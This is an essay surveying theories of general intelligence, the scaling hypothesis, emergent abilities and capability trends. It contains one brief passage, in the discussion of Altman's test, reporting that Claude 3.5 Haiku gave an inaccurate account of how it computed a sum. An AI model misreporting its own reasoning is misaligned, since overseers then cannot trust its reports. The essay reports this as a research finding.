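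Programmers usually begin with a specification. For a program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, they can state the correct output for every input, and then use a table or a formula. In 2012, Deutsch contrasted this with a program meant to find a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from the motion of galaxies. Nobody can specify the acceptable outputs in advance without already having the explanation.

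Deutsch concludes that developers will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He describes the history of chess programs as a series of ways to narrow the search to moves likely to win. An AGI could also decide to lose, play for the most interesting position, or invent another game. He thinks that because an AGI sets its own objectives and keeps revising them, training it towards someone else's would damage the ability that developers want.

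This argument confuses the objective that shapes a system with the objectives the system develops. Natural selection favoured genes that were copied more often, and it produced people who choose celibacy or study dark matter. Deutsch himself considers whether programmers could evolve an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that success would involve immense suffering, not that the experiment couldn't succeed. If selection by a fixed criterion could produce a mind that sets its own goals, training by a fixed criterion might do so too.

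His doubts about using tests to recognise an AGI are more convincing. The Turing test can show how long a program fools a judge, but there is no reason to expect a program that lasts longer to be closer to being a person. He had also thought that open-ended conversation was a possible sign of AGI, because only an AGI could hold one, but he has said that ChatGPT, which he doesn't regard as an AGI, proved him wrong.

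In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put a harder case to Deutsch. He asked whether GPT-8 would be AGI if it worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would fit gravity into quantum physics, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem. Altman added the condition that "it still just looked like a language model output", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

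Deutsch's answer conflicts less with his distrust of tests than it first appears to. In 2019 he wrote that we would know an AGI when we saw one, but that this wouldn't help anyone build it. He has since said, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story.

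A model's story of how it reached a result is also output, however, and can be wrong. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described carrying the 1, but the researchers had found that the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. To apply Altman's test, someone would need a record of how the discovery was made, including which ideas the system tried and dropped and what people had told it.

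Windows Central objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at anything else. Deutsch's theory implies that a system able to create one such explanation could create others. But that is the claim of universality itself, which a single discovery can't establish.

### Universality without progress

It is just as hard to observe that a system lacks Deutsch's property. In the Sana Labs interview *David Deutsch*, he said that Homo erectus and the Neanderthals must have had it too, because they made technology that seems impossible without explanatory knowledge. Yet early humans made much the same type of handaxe for over a million years.

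Deutsch attributes the lack of progress to oppression. He argues that early people used their creativity to learn their elders' skills exactly, and that their cultures punished deviation so effectively that almost nobody could conceive of an improvement. His evidence for the oppression is mainly the lack of progress it is supposed to explain. The same lack of progress would also fit an ability that grew gradually. Raymond Corbey and colleagues argued in 2016 that handaxe making may have been partly genetic, like birdsong, rather than wholly learned from other people.

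The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a similar difficulty about living people. Between 21% and 24% of Americans in a national literacy survey were at the lowest level. He described them as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could really explain quantum computing. Deutsch's theory allows for differences in memory, speed, interest and prior learning, so such failures don't refute it. But a defender of language models could make the same allowances for the models, and argue that if a million years without a new kind of tool is compatible with universality, so is a chatbot's failure to produce a theory.

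Deutsch could answer that such questions call for argument rather than proof. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, he remarks that nobody can prove anything about something they can't define. That also limits what he can claim about language models. He names a property, sketches the mechanism, and offers one observation that would persuade him a system has the property, but he gives no way to establish that a system lacks it.

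### A compact core or many pieces

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Their answers depended partly on what they thought intelligence was made of.

Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to have a compact core, so that a few deep insights into the design of minds could give a machine abilities in every field. His evidence was that evolution had turned an ape's brain into a human one with relatively few changes, and human brains can do mathematics and build rockets even though natural selection never rewarded either. He also compared a self-improving AI to Fermi's nuclear pile. If each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size, the AI's ability would grow rapidly by itself.

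Hanson thought that useful minds need a large stock of knowledge and specialised methods, and that general ability comes mostly from having enough good ones. He admired Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson thought one project was unlikely to take a sudden lead, because no single method or piece of knowledge would matter much and many groups would contribute.

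In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself for three days, with no human games to study. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that simple methods can be powerful. Hanson replied that one board game reveals little about intelligence in general.

Language models fit parts of both views. A short program can train one, as Yudkowsky's side would expect, but nearly all its knowledge comes from text that billions of people accumulated, which fits Hanson's view. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that models such as GPT-3 had simpler designs and generalised more widely than he had predicted in his debate with Hanson. This supports the idea of a compact learning method but weakens the case that a further core is still missing, because the simple method was already known.

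Of the two, only Yudkowsky needs a sharp threshold. He describes one precisely for growth, but he doesn't describe the core as precisely. A machine good only at improving chips and code might cross the growth threshold without being generally intelligent, and an ordinary person hasn't crossed it despite being generally intelligent.

### Making new methods on the spot

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, described the supposed core more fully in a series of arguments on the forum LessWrong in 2023. He took general intelligence to be the ability to model an unfamiliar domain and work out new methods for it while dealing with it. In his view, a system with an enormous collection of ready-made methods may lack this ability completely, while a system with little memory and few skills may have it in a weak form and still be general.

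Despite his all-or-nothing view, he thought in 2023 that AGI would probably come within ten years. He thought it needed a substantial breakthrough in design, but perhaps only one, comparable to the move from older, fully connected networks to transformers. In his view, developers could keep training networks by making small adjustments to their parameters. He also allowed that some very simple change to current methods might be enough.

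He defended this with the analogy of a machine that needs ten components. If engineers have built nine, having made no progress on the tenth doesn't mean the machine is far off. A sceptic on the forum replied that the tenth component might be much harder to build than the others, or might turn out to consist of many parts. Counting components can't settle this, because nobody knows which components general intelligence needs.

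Ruthenis's property has the advantage that researchers can test for it with tasks unlike anything in the training data, but the tests so far don't show a clean division. The transformer that Lake and Baroni trained on invented words formed new rules without any change to its parameters, though only for one small type of task. Ruthenis could say that the transformer had learned a narrow method for that type of puzzle. But to keep the difference all or nothing, he would need to say how wide a range of unfamiliar tasks a system must handle before the same performance counts as the general ability.

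### An undiscovered learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and the brain, argues in *Foom and Doom* (2025) that the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general-purpose learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He thinks someone who found it could build a system far more capable than today's, with much less computing power than the large laboratories now use.

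He points to the similar structure of much of the cortex and to its flexibility. In people blind from an early age, for instance, areas that normally process sight help with reading Braille. People also developed language, science and industry without text from an earlier civilisation to learn from.

Byrnes attributes the success of language models to imitation. When a model runs, its prediction of what a person would write next becomes its own next word. This means language models can acquire human skills directly from human behaviour, including skills they couldn't have developed by themselves. Human brains don't work this way. A child who can predict that her father is about to say "bedtime" feels no push to say it herself, and when she does copy someone, she usually has a reason for wanting to.

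The size of the genome also seems to favour a simple algorithm. At 2 bits for each of about 3 billion letters, it holds roughly 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. But this compares the instructions for building a learner with the result of learning. The program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the finished model. And 750 megabytes is enough to specify a lot of specialised machinery in the brain, even though most of the genome has other functions or none.

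Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises another problem for the imitation theory, because it reinforces solutions that work, whether or not a person wrote them. Byrnes can reply that this training succeeds only because the model first learned by imitation to produce sensible attempts. That reply would be harder to defend if such training kept extending models' abilities into areas where human writing contains little to imitate.

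In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Byrnes says that he doesn't expect language models to scale to AGI, but objects to a forecast that gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within about seven years. He argues that someone may have discovered the right approach ten or more years ago, and that nobody has heard of it because it doesn't yet do anything impressive. He guesses that once a new approach visibly solves problems that language models can't, AGI will be only zero to two years away.

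That forecast makes his account easy to confirm but hard to refute. A small system that learned a wide range of skills from modest experience, with no human text to imitate, would strongly support him. Until one appears, he predicts no visible progress, but there would also be none if the algorithm didn't exist. Language models offer a better chance to refute his account, since he predicts that they will stall.

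### Human and animal minds

All these accounts rely on the contrast between other animals and people, the only species known to have developed something like general intelligence. Darwin thought people and other animals differed in degree, but in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that they differ in kind.

Many animals notice that two things look alike and learn what usually follows what. According to Penn and his colleagues, only people can represent a relation apart from the things it connects, keep track of which thing plays which role, and compare one relation with another. These abilities let people see that a general is to an army roughly as a conductor is to an orchestra, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

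One of their test cases uses Shannon's measure of uncertainty. In an experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues in 2001, two baboons saw a display of 16 icons that were either all the same or all different. They then chose which of two new displays showed the same relation. They learned to do it, which seems to show that they grasped sameness and difference. But their accuracy fell when the displays contained fewer icons. If pᵢ is the share of icons of type i, the variety in a display is

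H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Sixteen identical icons have a variety of 0 bits, sixteen different ones have log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and two different ones have 1 bit. The relation "different" holds for two different icons just as it does for sixteen, so a baboon that understood it should do about equally well with both. Penn and his colleagues concluded that the animals were responding to how varied the display looked.

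Their account is the most complete of these. They name a property, point to tests for it, and describe a candidate mechanism in a model called LISA, which Holyoak developed with John Hummel. LISA represents "John loves Mary" by firing the units for John in time with those for the lover, and the units for Mary in time with those for the loved one. LISA is therefore a network that keeps track of roles, as Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

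Later animal experiments made the line less clear. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical cards, then matched pairs by their relation. Shown two squares of the same size, they chose two circles of the same size over two of different sizes. Penn's group had already argued that an animal could pass such tests by comparing how varied each pair is, so the result doesn't refute their view. The psychologist Dedre Gentner has argued that children become skilled with relations largely by learning words for them, such as "same". On her view, part of the apparent difference in kind comes from language.

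Language models then began to pass such tests. In 2023 Holyoak himself, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, found that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several types of analogy problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 with letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet. People did nearly as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Webb and his colleagues answered that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the puzzles. If relational reasoning is what separates human minds from animal ones, language models have at least part of it, so its absence can't be what separates them from general intelligence.

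### What neuron counts can show

In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up, though a difference in kind between minds might lead one to expect an unusual brain. Her group dissolved brain tissue into a liquid, stained the nuclei of the neurons, and counted them in samples. They found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Rodent brains scale differently, and one with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

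| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee (estimate) | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no figure | 37 billion |

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted the elephant's neurons in 2014 and found 98% of them in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. She attributes human ability largely to the number of neurons in the cortex. But that same year Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, using a different counting method, estimated that a pilot whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a person. If their figure is right, the number of cortical neurons isn't enough to explain the difference either.

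The primate figures give limited support to continuity. They remove one reason to expect a special human organ of thought, and they show that evolution could get from an ape-like brain to a human one largely by enlarging it. But the larger brain could still work differently. A neuron count doesn't measure how the neurons connect or what they compute, just as a network's parameter count doesn't show whether the network adds by rule or from memory. Extra neurons might also have pushed some process past a threshold, as extra layers did in Fermi's pile.

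A threefold increase in neurons also seems small for the difference in what the two species have achieved. (GPT-3 has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.) Culture may account for much of the rest. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. Both groups got roughly 68% of the problems about space, quantity and cause right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored about twice as high as the chimpanzees. A modest advantage in learning from others could have large effects if each generation kept the previous one's discoveries and added to them.

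Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised among people and taught signs for years have not acquired a human language. Children can even create one. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils arrived with only the gestures they used at home. They developed a shared sign language that no adult taught them, and younger pupils then gave it a more regular grammar.

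## The scaling hypothesis and the case for continuity, from 2018

According to the scaling hypothesis, a simple neural network and a simple training method are enough for general intelligence if the network, its training data and the computing power are large enough. The essayist Gwern made the best-known case for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), where he compared it to the idea that a human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain.

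### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed

In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT, a transformer with 117 million parameters. It had learned to predict the text of books, and OpenAI then trained it separately for each task, such as answering questions about a passage. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could do some tasks without this extra training. For example, it could summarise an article, though poorly, if someone put "TL;DR:" at the end, because people on the web often write a summary after those letters.

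GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was 117 times as large as GPT-2. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given several English words with their French translations, then one more English word, it would continue with the French for that word. Gwern calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and stresses that OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for it.

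Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on addition. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit sum right, about 80% of three-digit sums, 25% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Some of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. GPT-3 was therefore not just recalling sums it had memorized, but it couldn't reliably add column by column either.

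Gwern had expected the gains from size to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, since several large models from other laboratories had been disappointing. Others were less surprised. The post *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* compares GPT-3 with earlier models on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction, and estimates that ordinary progress would have reached the same score in one or two more years. Both reactions make sense, because GPT-3 predicted text only slightly better than the trend implied, but the trend gave little reason to expect a model that learns from examples in its prompt.

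### The scaling laws

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how loss depends on size. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web text. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, Nc is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³, and L is the loss in nats per token. Multiplying the parameters by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. The formula gives 2.74 nats for 150 million parameters, 2.30 for 1.5 billion, 1.93 for 15 billion and 1.62 for 150 billion. Each step adds ten times as many parameters as the previous one but reduces the loss by less. To halve the loss, a developer would need about 9,000 times the parameters.

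Kaplan and his colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This encouraged people who thought that size mattered more than clever design. The law also held for models much larger than those used to fit it. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* notes that the largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

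But the simple formula can't hold forever, because it takes the loss towards zero, and even a perfect predictor couldn't always predict what people write. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws would contradict each other at around 10¹² parameters and 1.7 nats per token, though they thought the parameter figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Later versions of the formula include a minimum loss above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a law a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental settings.

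Kaplan's team also gave wrong advice about how to divide computing power between model size and data. They recommended that a laboratory with ten times the computing power use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion, but four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

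Much of the disagreement came from how the two teams counted parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, while Hoffmann included them. In one of Kaplan's small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, this left out 6.4 million parameters and counted only about 400,000. In a model the size of GPT-2, it left out only about 5% of the parameters, so the omission distorted the slope between small models and large ones.

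Hoffmann's team fitted the loss with a separate term for each bottleneck:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens, A and B are constants, and E is the floor, the surprise that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They put E at 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data, refitted the formula and got about 1.82. It also found that the original margins of error were far too narrow.

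### From prediction to understanding

The scaling laws are about loss. To get from loss to intelligence, Gwern needs the argument that good enough prediction takes understanding, which Shannon's readers and Hutter's prize had already suggested. His version can be set out in steps:

1. People write about objects, causes and each other's intentions, so what they write next depends on these things.
2. A model that takes no account of them will predict some tokens worse than it could.
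3. Training favours any change in the parameters that lowers the loss, on those tokens as on any others.
4. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can get much closer to the floor only by understanding what the text is about.
5. Larger models with more data keep getting closer to the floor.
6. So a large enough model will understand what the text is about.

In support of step 4, Gwern describes what a model that predicts one character at a time learns during training. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers its loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning whole words lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words often occur near each other lowers it to below 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains get very small. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the loss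 by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is dead lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because they depend most on what we would call intelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a similar example in 2023. A detective novel has a complicated plot and many clues, and on the last page the detective gathers everyone to name the criminal. Predicting the next word after "the criminal is" requires working out who did it.

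If a model gives eight suspects equal probability, its loss on the culprit's name is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A model that solves the case reduces that loss to nearly zero. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, this lowers the average loss by about 0.00003 bits per token.

### Where the argument is weak

Training rewards whatever predicts the text, so a model could lower its loss further without working as a thoughtful reader would, contrary to what step 4 assumes. In detective novels the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect, and is often someone helpful whom the author keeps mentioning for no clear reason. If a model learned such conventions and gave the right name a probability of 1/2, it would save 2 of the 3 bits without following any clues. It could save all 3 if its training data included a review that gave away the ending.

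Gwern accepts in reply that networks are "lazy", picking up memorised answers and shallow associations first. But no network can memorise all the arithmetic on the internet. As the examples pile up, he argues, the smallest part of a network that predicts them all is one that does arithmetic, and training will eventually switch to it. Neel Nanda and colleagues observed such a switch in 2023, in a small network trained on addition that starts again from zero at 113, as hours do at 12. The network first memorised its training examples, then developed a method that also worked on sums it had not seen.

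However, the method used sines and cosines, which is not how children learn to add. So even if Gwern is right that variety forces a network to do more than memorise, the network may not end up thinking as people do. That hardly matters to someone who defines general intelligence by what a system can do, as long as the network's method works as widely as the human one. Guessing the culprit from the conventions of detective stories doesn't meet that condition, because those conventions are useless to a real detective.

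Gwern's benchmark for success has a related problem. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asked how anyone could deny that a model understood if it predicted every string as well as a person. Even small models beat people on average at guessing the next token, but a model can make up for a bad guess about the murderer in a detective story with slightly better guesses about thousands of commas. Matching people on every string is much more demanding, and average loss can't show whether a model does it.

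The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts that models will keep improving at prediction, but doubts that a feasible increase in size will bring the abilities people care about. Those abilities might depend on a final reduction in loss too small for any ordinary test set to detect. By Hoffmann's formula, reducing the loss due to limited model size from 0.1 nats to 0.0001 takes about 700 million times as many parameters. The scaling laws don't show how much ability lies in that range. The two estimates of the loss floor differ by 0.13 nats, or about 0.19 bits, which is thousands of times the difference that predicting the detective's announcement makes to the loss.

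A defender of scaling can answer that a model doesn't have to learn to solve mysteries from the last pages of detective stories. Training on court reports, bug reports and medical case histories also rewards working out a cause from clues, often at many tokens per page. It is an empirical question whether a model develops one general skill from all of these or a separate trick for each. According to the post, enthusiasts rely mainly on experience here, arguing that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, so the next step should help as well.

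Gwern himself had not found the argument convincing before GPT-3. He thought it was logically sound but felt like a magic trick. He worried that the necessary text might not exist, that the models might have to be impossibly large, or that they might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind because the results kept improving.

Gwern may have overstated one of those results. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. If so, the loss fell by only about a quarter, since 3.3 bits is 2.3 nats. The smaller drop makes the new abilities more striking, but it also makes it harder to guess what a further drop would bring. Gwern said he knew of nobody who could predict that.

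### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated scaling on Aaronson's blog, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker separated the question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether making such models larger will lead to AGI. He thought people do not work like GPT-3, partly because it had trained on about half a trillion words, or 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. He thought the second question was ill-conceived because he considers "general intelligence" a meaningless concept.

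Pinker defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. The same move in basketball is clever for a player who wants to win and stupid for one who wants to lose, so he concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Engineers can build machines that are better at translating or emptying dishwashers, but in his view there is no further quantity that all these machines have more or less of.

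Aaronson admitted that he had no definition and instead offered the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would arrive at special relativity within hours. If the mind is a computation, such a program is possible in principle, since it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Almost everyone would call it superintelligent, so in Aaronson's view only the engineering question remains, which he didn't claim to be able to answer.

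Pinker replied that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up lets a search cover theories only about 10 bits longer. Einstein also had poor judgement outside his field, and even a very fast physicist has to wait for experiments. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for skipping bad theories as well as the extra speed.

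Aaronson's example of a faster Einstein shows that the question makes sense, because we can ask, without first defining intelligence, whether a program would do what Einstein did. But the example describes a goal without giving a scale on which GPT-3 is part of the way there. A faster Einstein has the same mechanism as the original, whereas a language model would have to acquire one. Aaronson allowed that all progress in AI so far might have covered 0% of the distance.

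The two also differed about the near future. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had been collecting GPT-3's silly mistakes. Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid such mistakes, because he thought they lacked a model of the world. He said nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email or write a legal brief, except as a demonstration. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people were soon using it for both. Pinker had underestimated how useful text prediction could become. The success of chatbots doesn't refute his separate view of how children learn language.

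### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported that dozens of abilities did not improve smoothly with scale, even though loss did. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the results of the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, models of the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. On an exam covering 57 subjects, several families of models did no better than guessing until they had about 70 billion parameters or more.

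Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. As with the ten-digit answers discussed earlier, a model that gets each token right with probability p gives an entirely correct ten-token answer with probability p¹⁰:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token, in bits | Ten-token answers entirely right |
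|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The first 0.68 bits of improvement barely affect the score, while the last 0.31 bits raise it from 11% to 90%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually with size. With more test questions, they found that the smaller models scored above zero after all. In a large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a suitable score.

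This explains why many jumps look sharp, but the jumps still matter. A strict score is the right one for people who need the whole answer to be correct. A bridge designer can't use a sum with one wrong digit out of ten, and a nearly correct program is of little use to someone who needs one that works.

Scoring does not account for every case, either. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several tests their models did no better than guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved, even when the researchers used a gradual score. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes. In those cases something in the models seems to have changed, although the loss fell smoothly.

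Kaplan and colleagues had foreseen this possibility in 2020. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, which can grow steadily while the technologies behind the growth appear one at a time.

### How separate skills add up to a smooth curve

Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark turned that comparison into mathematics in 2023 with their quantization model. They assumed that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, that it either has a skill or lacks it, and that each skill lowers the loss on the tokens where it is useful. Some skills are useful constantly and others hardly ever. If the network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and skill number k helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a), the loss that remains after n skills is proportional to

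Σ 1/k^(1+a), over all k above n ≈ 1/(a·nᵃ)

This is a power law. With a = 0.076, learning ten times as many skills multiplies the remaining loss by about 0.84. If the number of skills a network can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, the loss follows Kaplan's slope, even though the network learned each skill in a single jump. The jumps aren't visible in the total loss because there are so many skills and each reduces the loss so little on average.

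To test the idea, Michaud and his colleagues created many small puzzles. In each, the network had to say whether the number of 1s in three particular places of a string was odd or even, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, while their average loss fell along a power law. In real language models, though, the loss dropped suddenly on only some tokens as the models grew, and fell gradually on others. The researchers could group tokens into plausible skills, such as continuing a numbered list, but the frequencies of these groups agreed only roughly with the theory.

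Both sides of the dispute can draw on the model. It shows how growth alone could lead to ever more skills, which supports the case for continuity. But it also gives opponents a reason to expect this to take a long time, because the order of learning depends on how often a skill helps to predict text, not on how much the skill matters. A skill that helps with one token in a billion would come up about 1,400 times in Chinchilla's training data, which might be plenty for learning a simple trick but far too few for learning a new way of reasoning.

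Even pure memorisation can produce a power law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) cites Marcus Hutter's 2021 demonstration of this. For example, an addition table might start empty and store every sum it encounters. If the k-th most common sum has a share proportional to 1/k², then after n examples the table will usually contain the √n or so most common sums. The chance that the next sum is missing falls in proportion to 1/√n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, even though the table has no rule for carrying.

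The slope may depend more on the text than on what the network does with it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the slope for increasing training data from two measurements of the text. The uncertainty about the next token falls as n^−γ when a predictor uses the n preceding tokens, and the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as n^−β when they are n tokens apart. Detecting connections at distance n takes about n^(2β) tokens of training data, so a model trained on P tokens can use about P^(1/(2β)) preceding tokens, and its excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). With β = 1, for example, using ten times as many preceding tokens takes 100 times as much training data.

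A memorising table, a collection of separate skills and a gradually improving general method can thus all produce the same kind of smooth curve. Researchers can't tell from a smooth rise in score whether the underlying mechanism also changes continuously. Nor can sceptics conclude that a language model is a memorising table just because such a table could produce the same curve.

### The trend in abilities since 2023

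In late 2024 some people in the industry began to doubt that larger models would keep improving at the same rate. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2025), Marcus cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that models were hitting the same ceiling, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who had told an audience that the scaling laws "are not physical laws". Yet the models' measured abilities were improving faster than before.

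Epoch AI, a research institute, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as the model's ability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates ability and difficulty together. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The points have no other meaning, so a straight line on the index doesn't show that intelligence grows at a constant rate.

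In an analysis of data up to late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Its edition of September 2026 divides the models into two groups. The best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their best score, as Epoch AI reports, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. (Scores shift slightly between editions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 153.99 points in Epoch AI's earlier analysis and has 153.06 in the September edition.)

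The other widely used measure looks at how long tasks take people. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems timed skilled professionals on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With k = 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks. In *Old/New*, Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The horizon has therefore grown nearly fourfold a year over the whole series and about sevenfold a year since 2023.

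METR warns against overinterpreting this. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs are messier. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third, so human working time captures only part of what makes a task hard for a model. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the curve itself almost guarantees a continued exponential trend once a new model solves one more long task, especially since METR mainly adds models it expects to advance the frontier.

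Both measures sped up during 2024. Epoch estimates that the change came in April for its own index and in October for METR's horizons. The first reasoning models came out in September, so if the April date were exact, something else must have started the acceleration. But few models set records that year, so the date is uncertain, and other evidence also points to reasoning training. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1 started from the same pretrained network as V3 and went through extensive reinforcement learning. It has 139.7 points in Epoch's data, compared with 133.1 for V3. The difference is more than a year's progress at the older rate, and none of it came from further pretraining.

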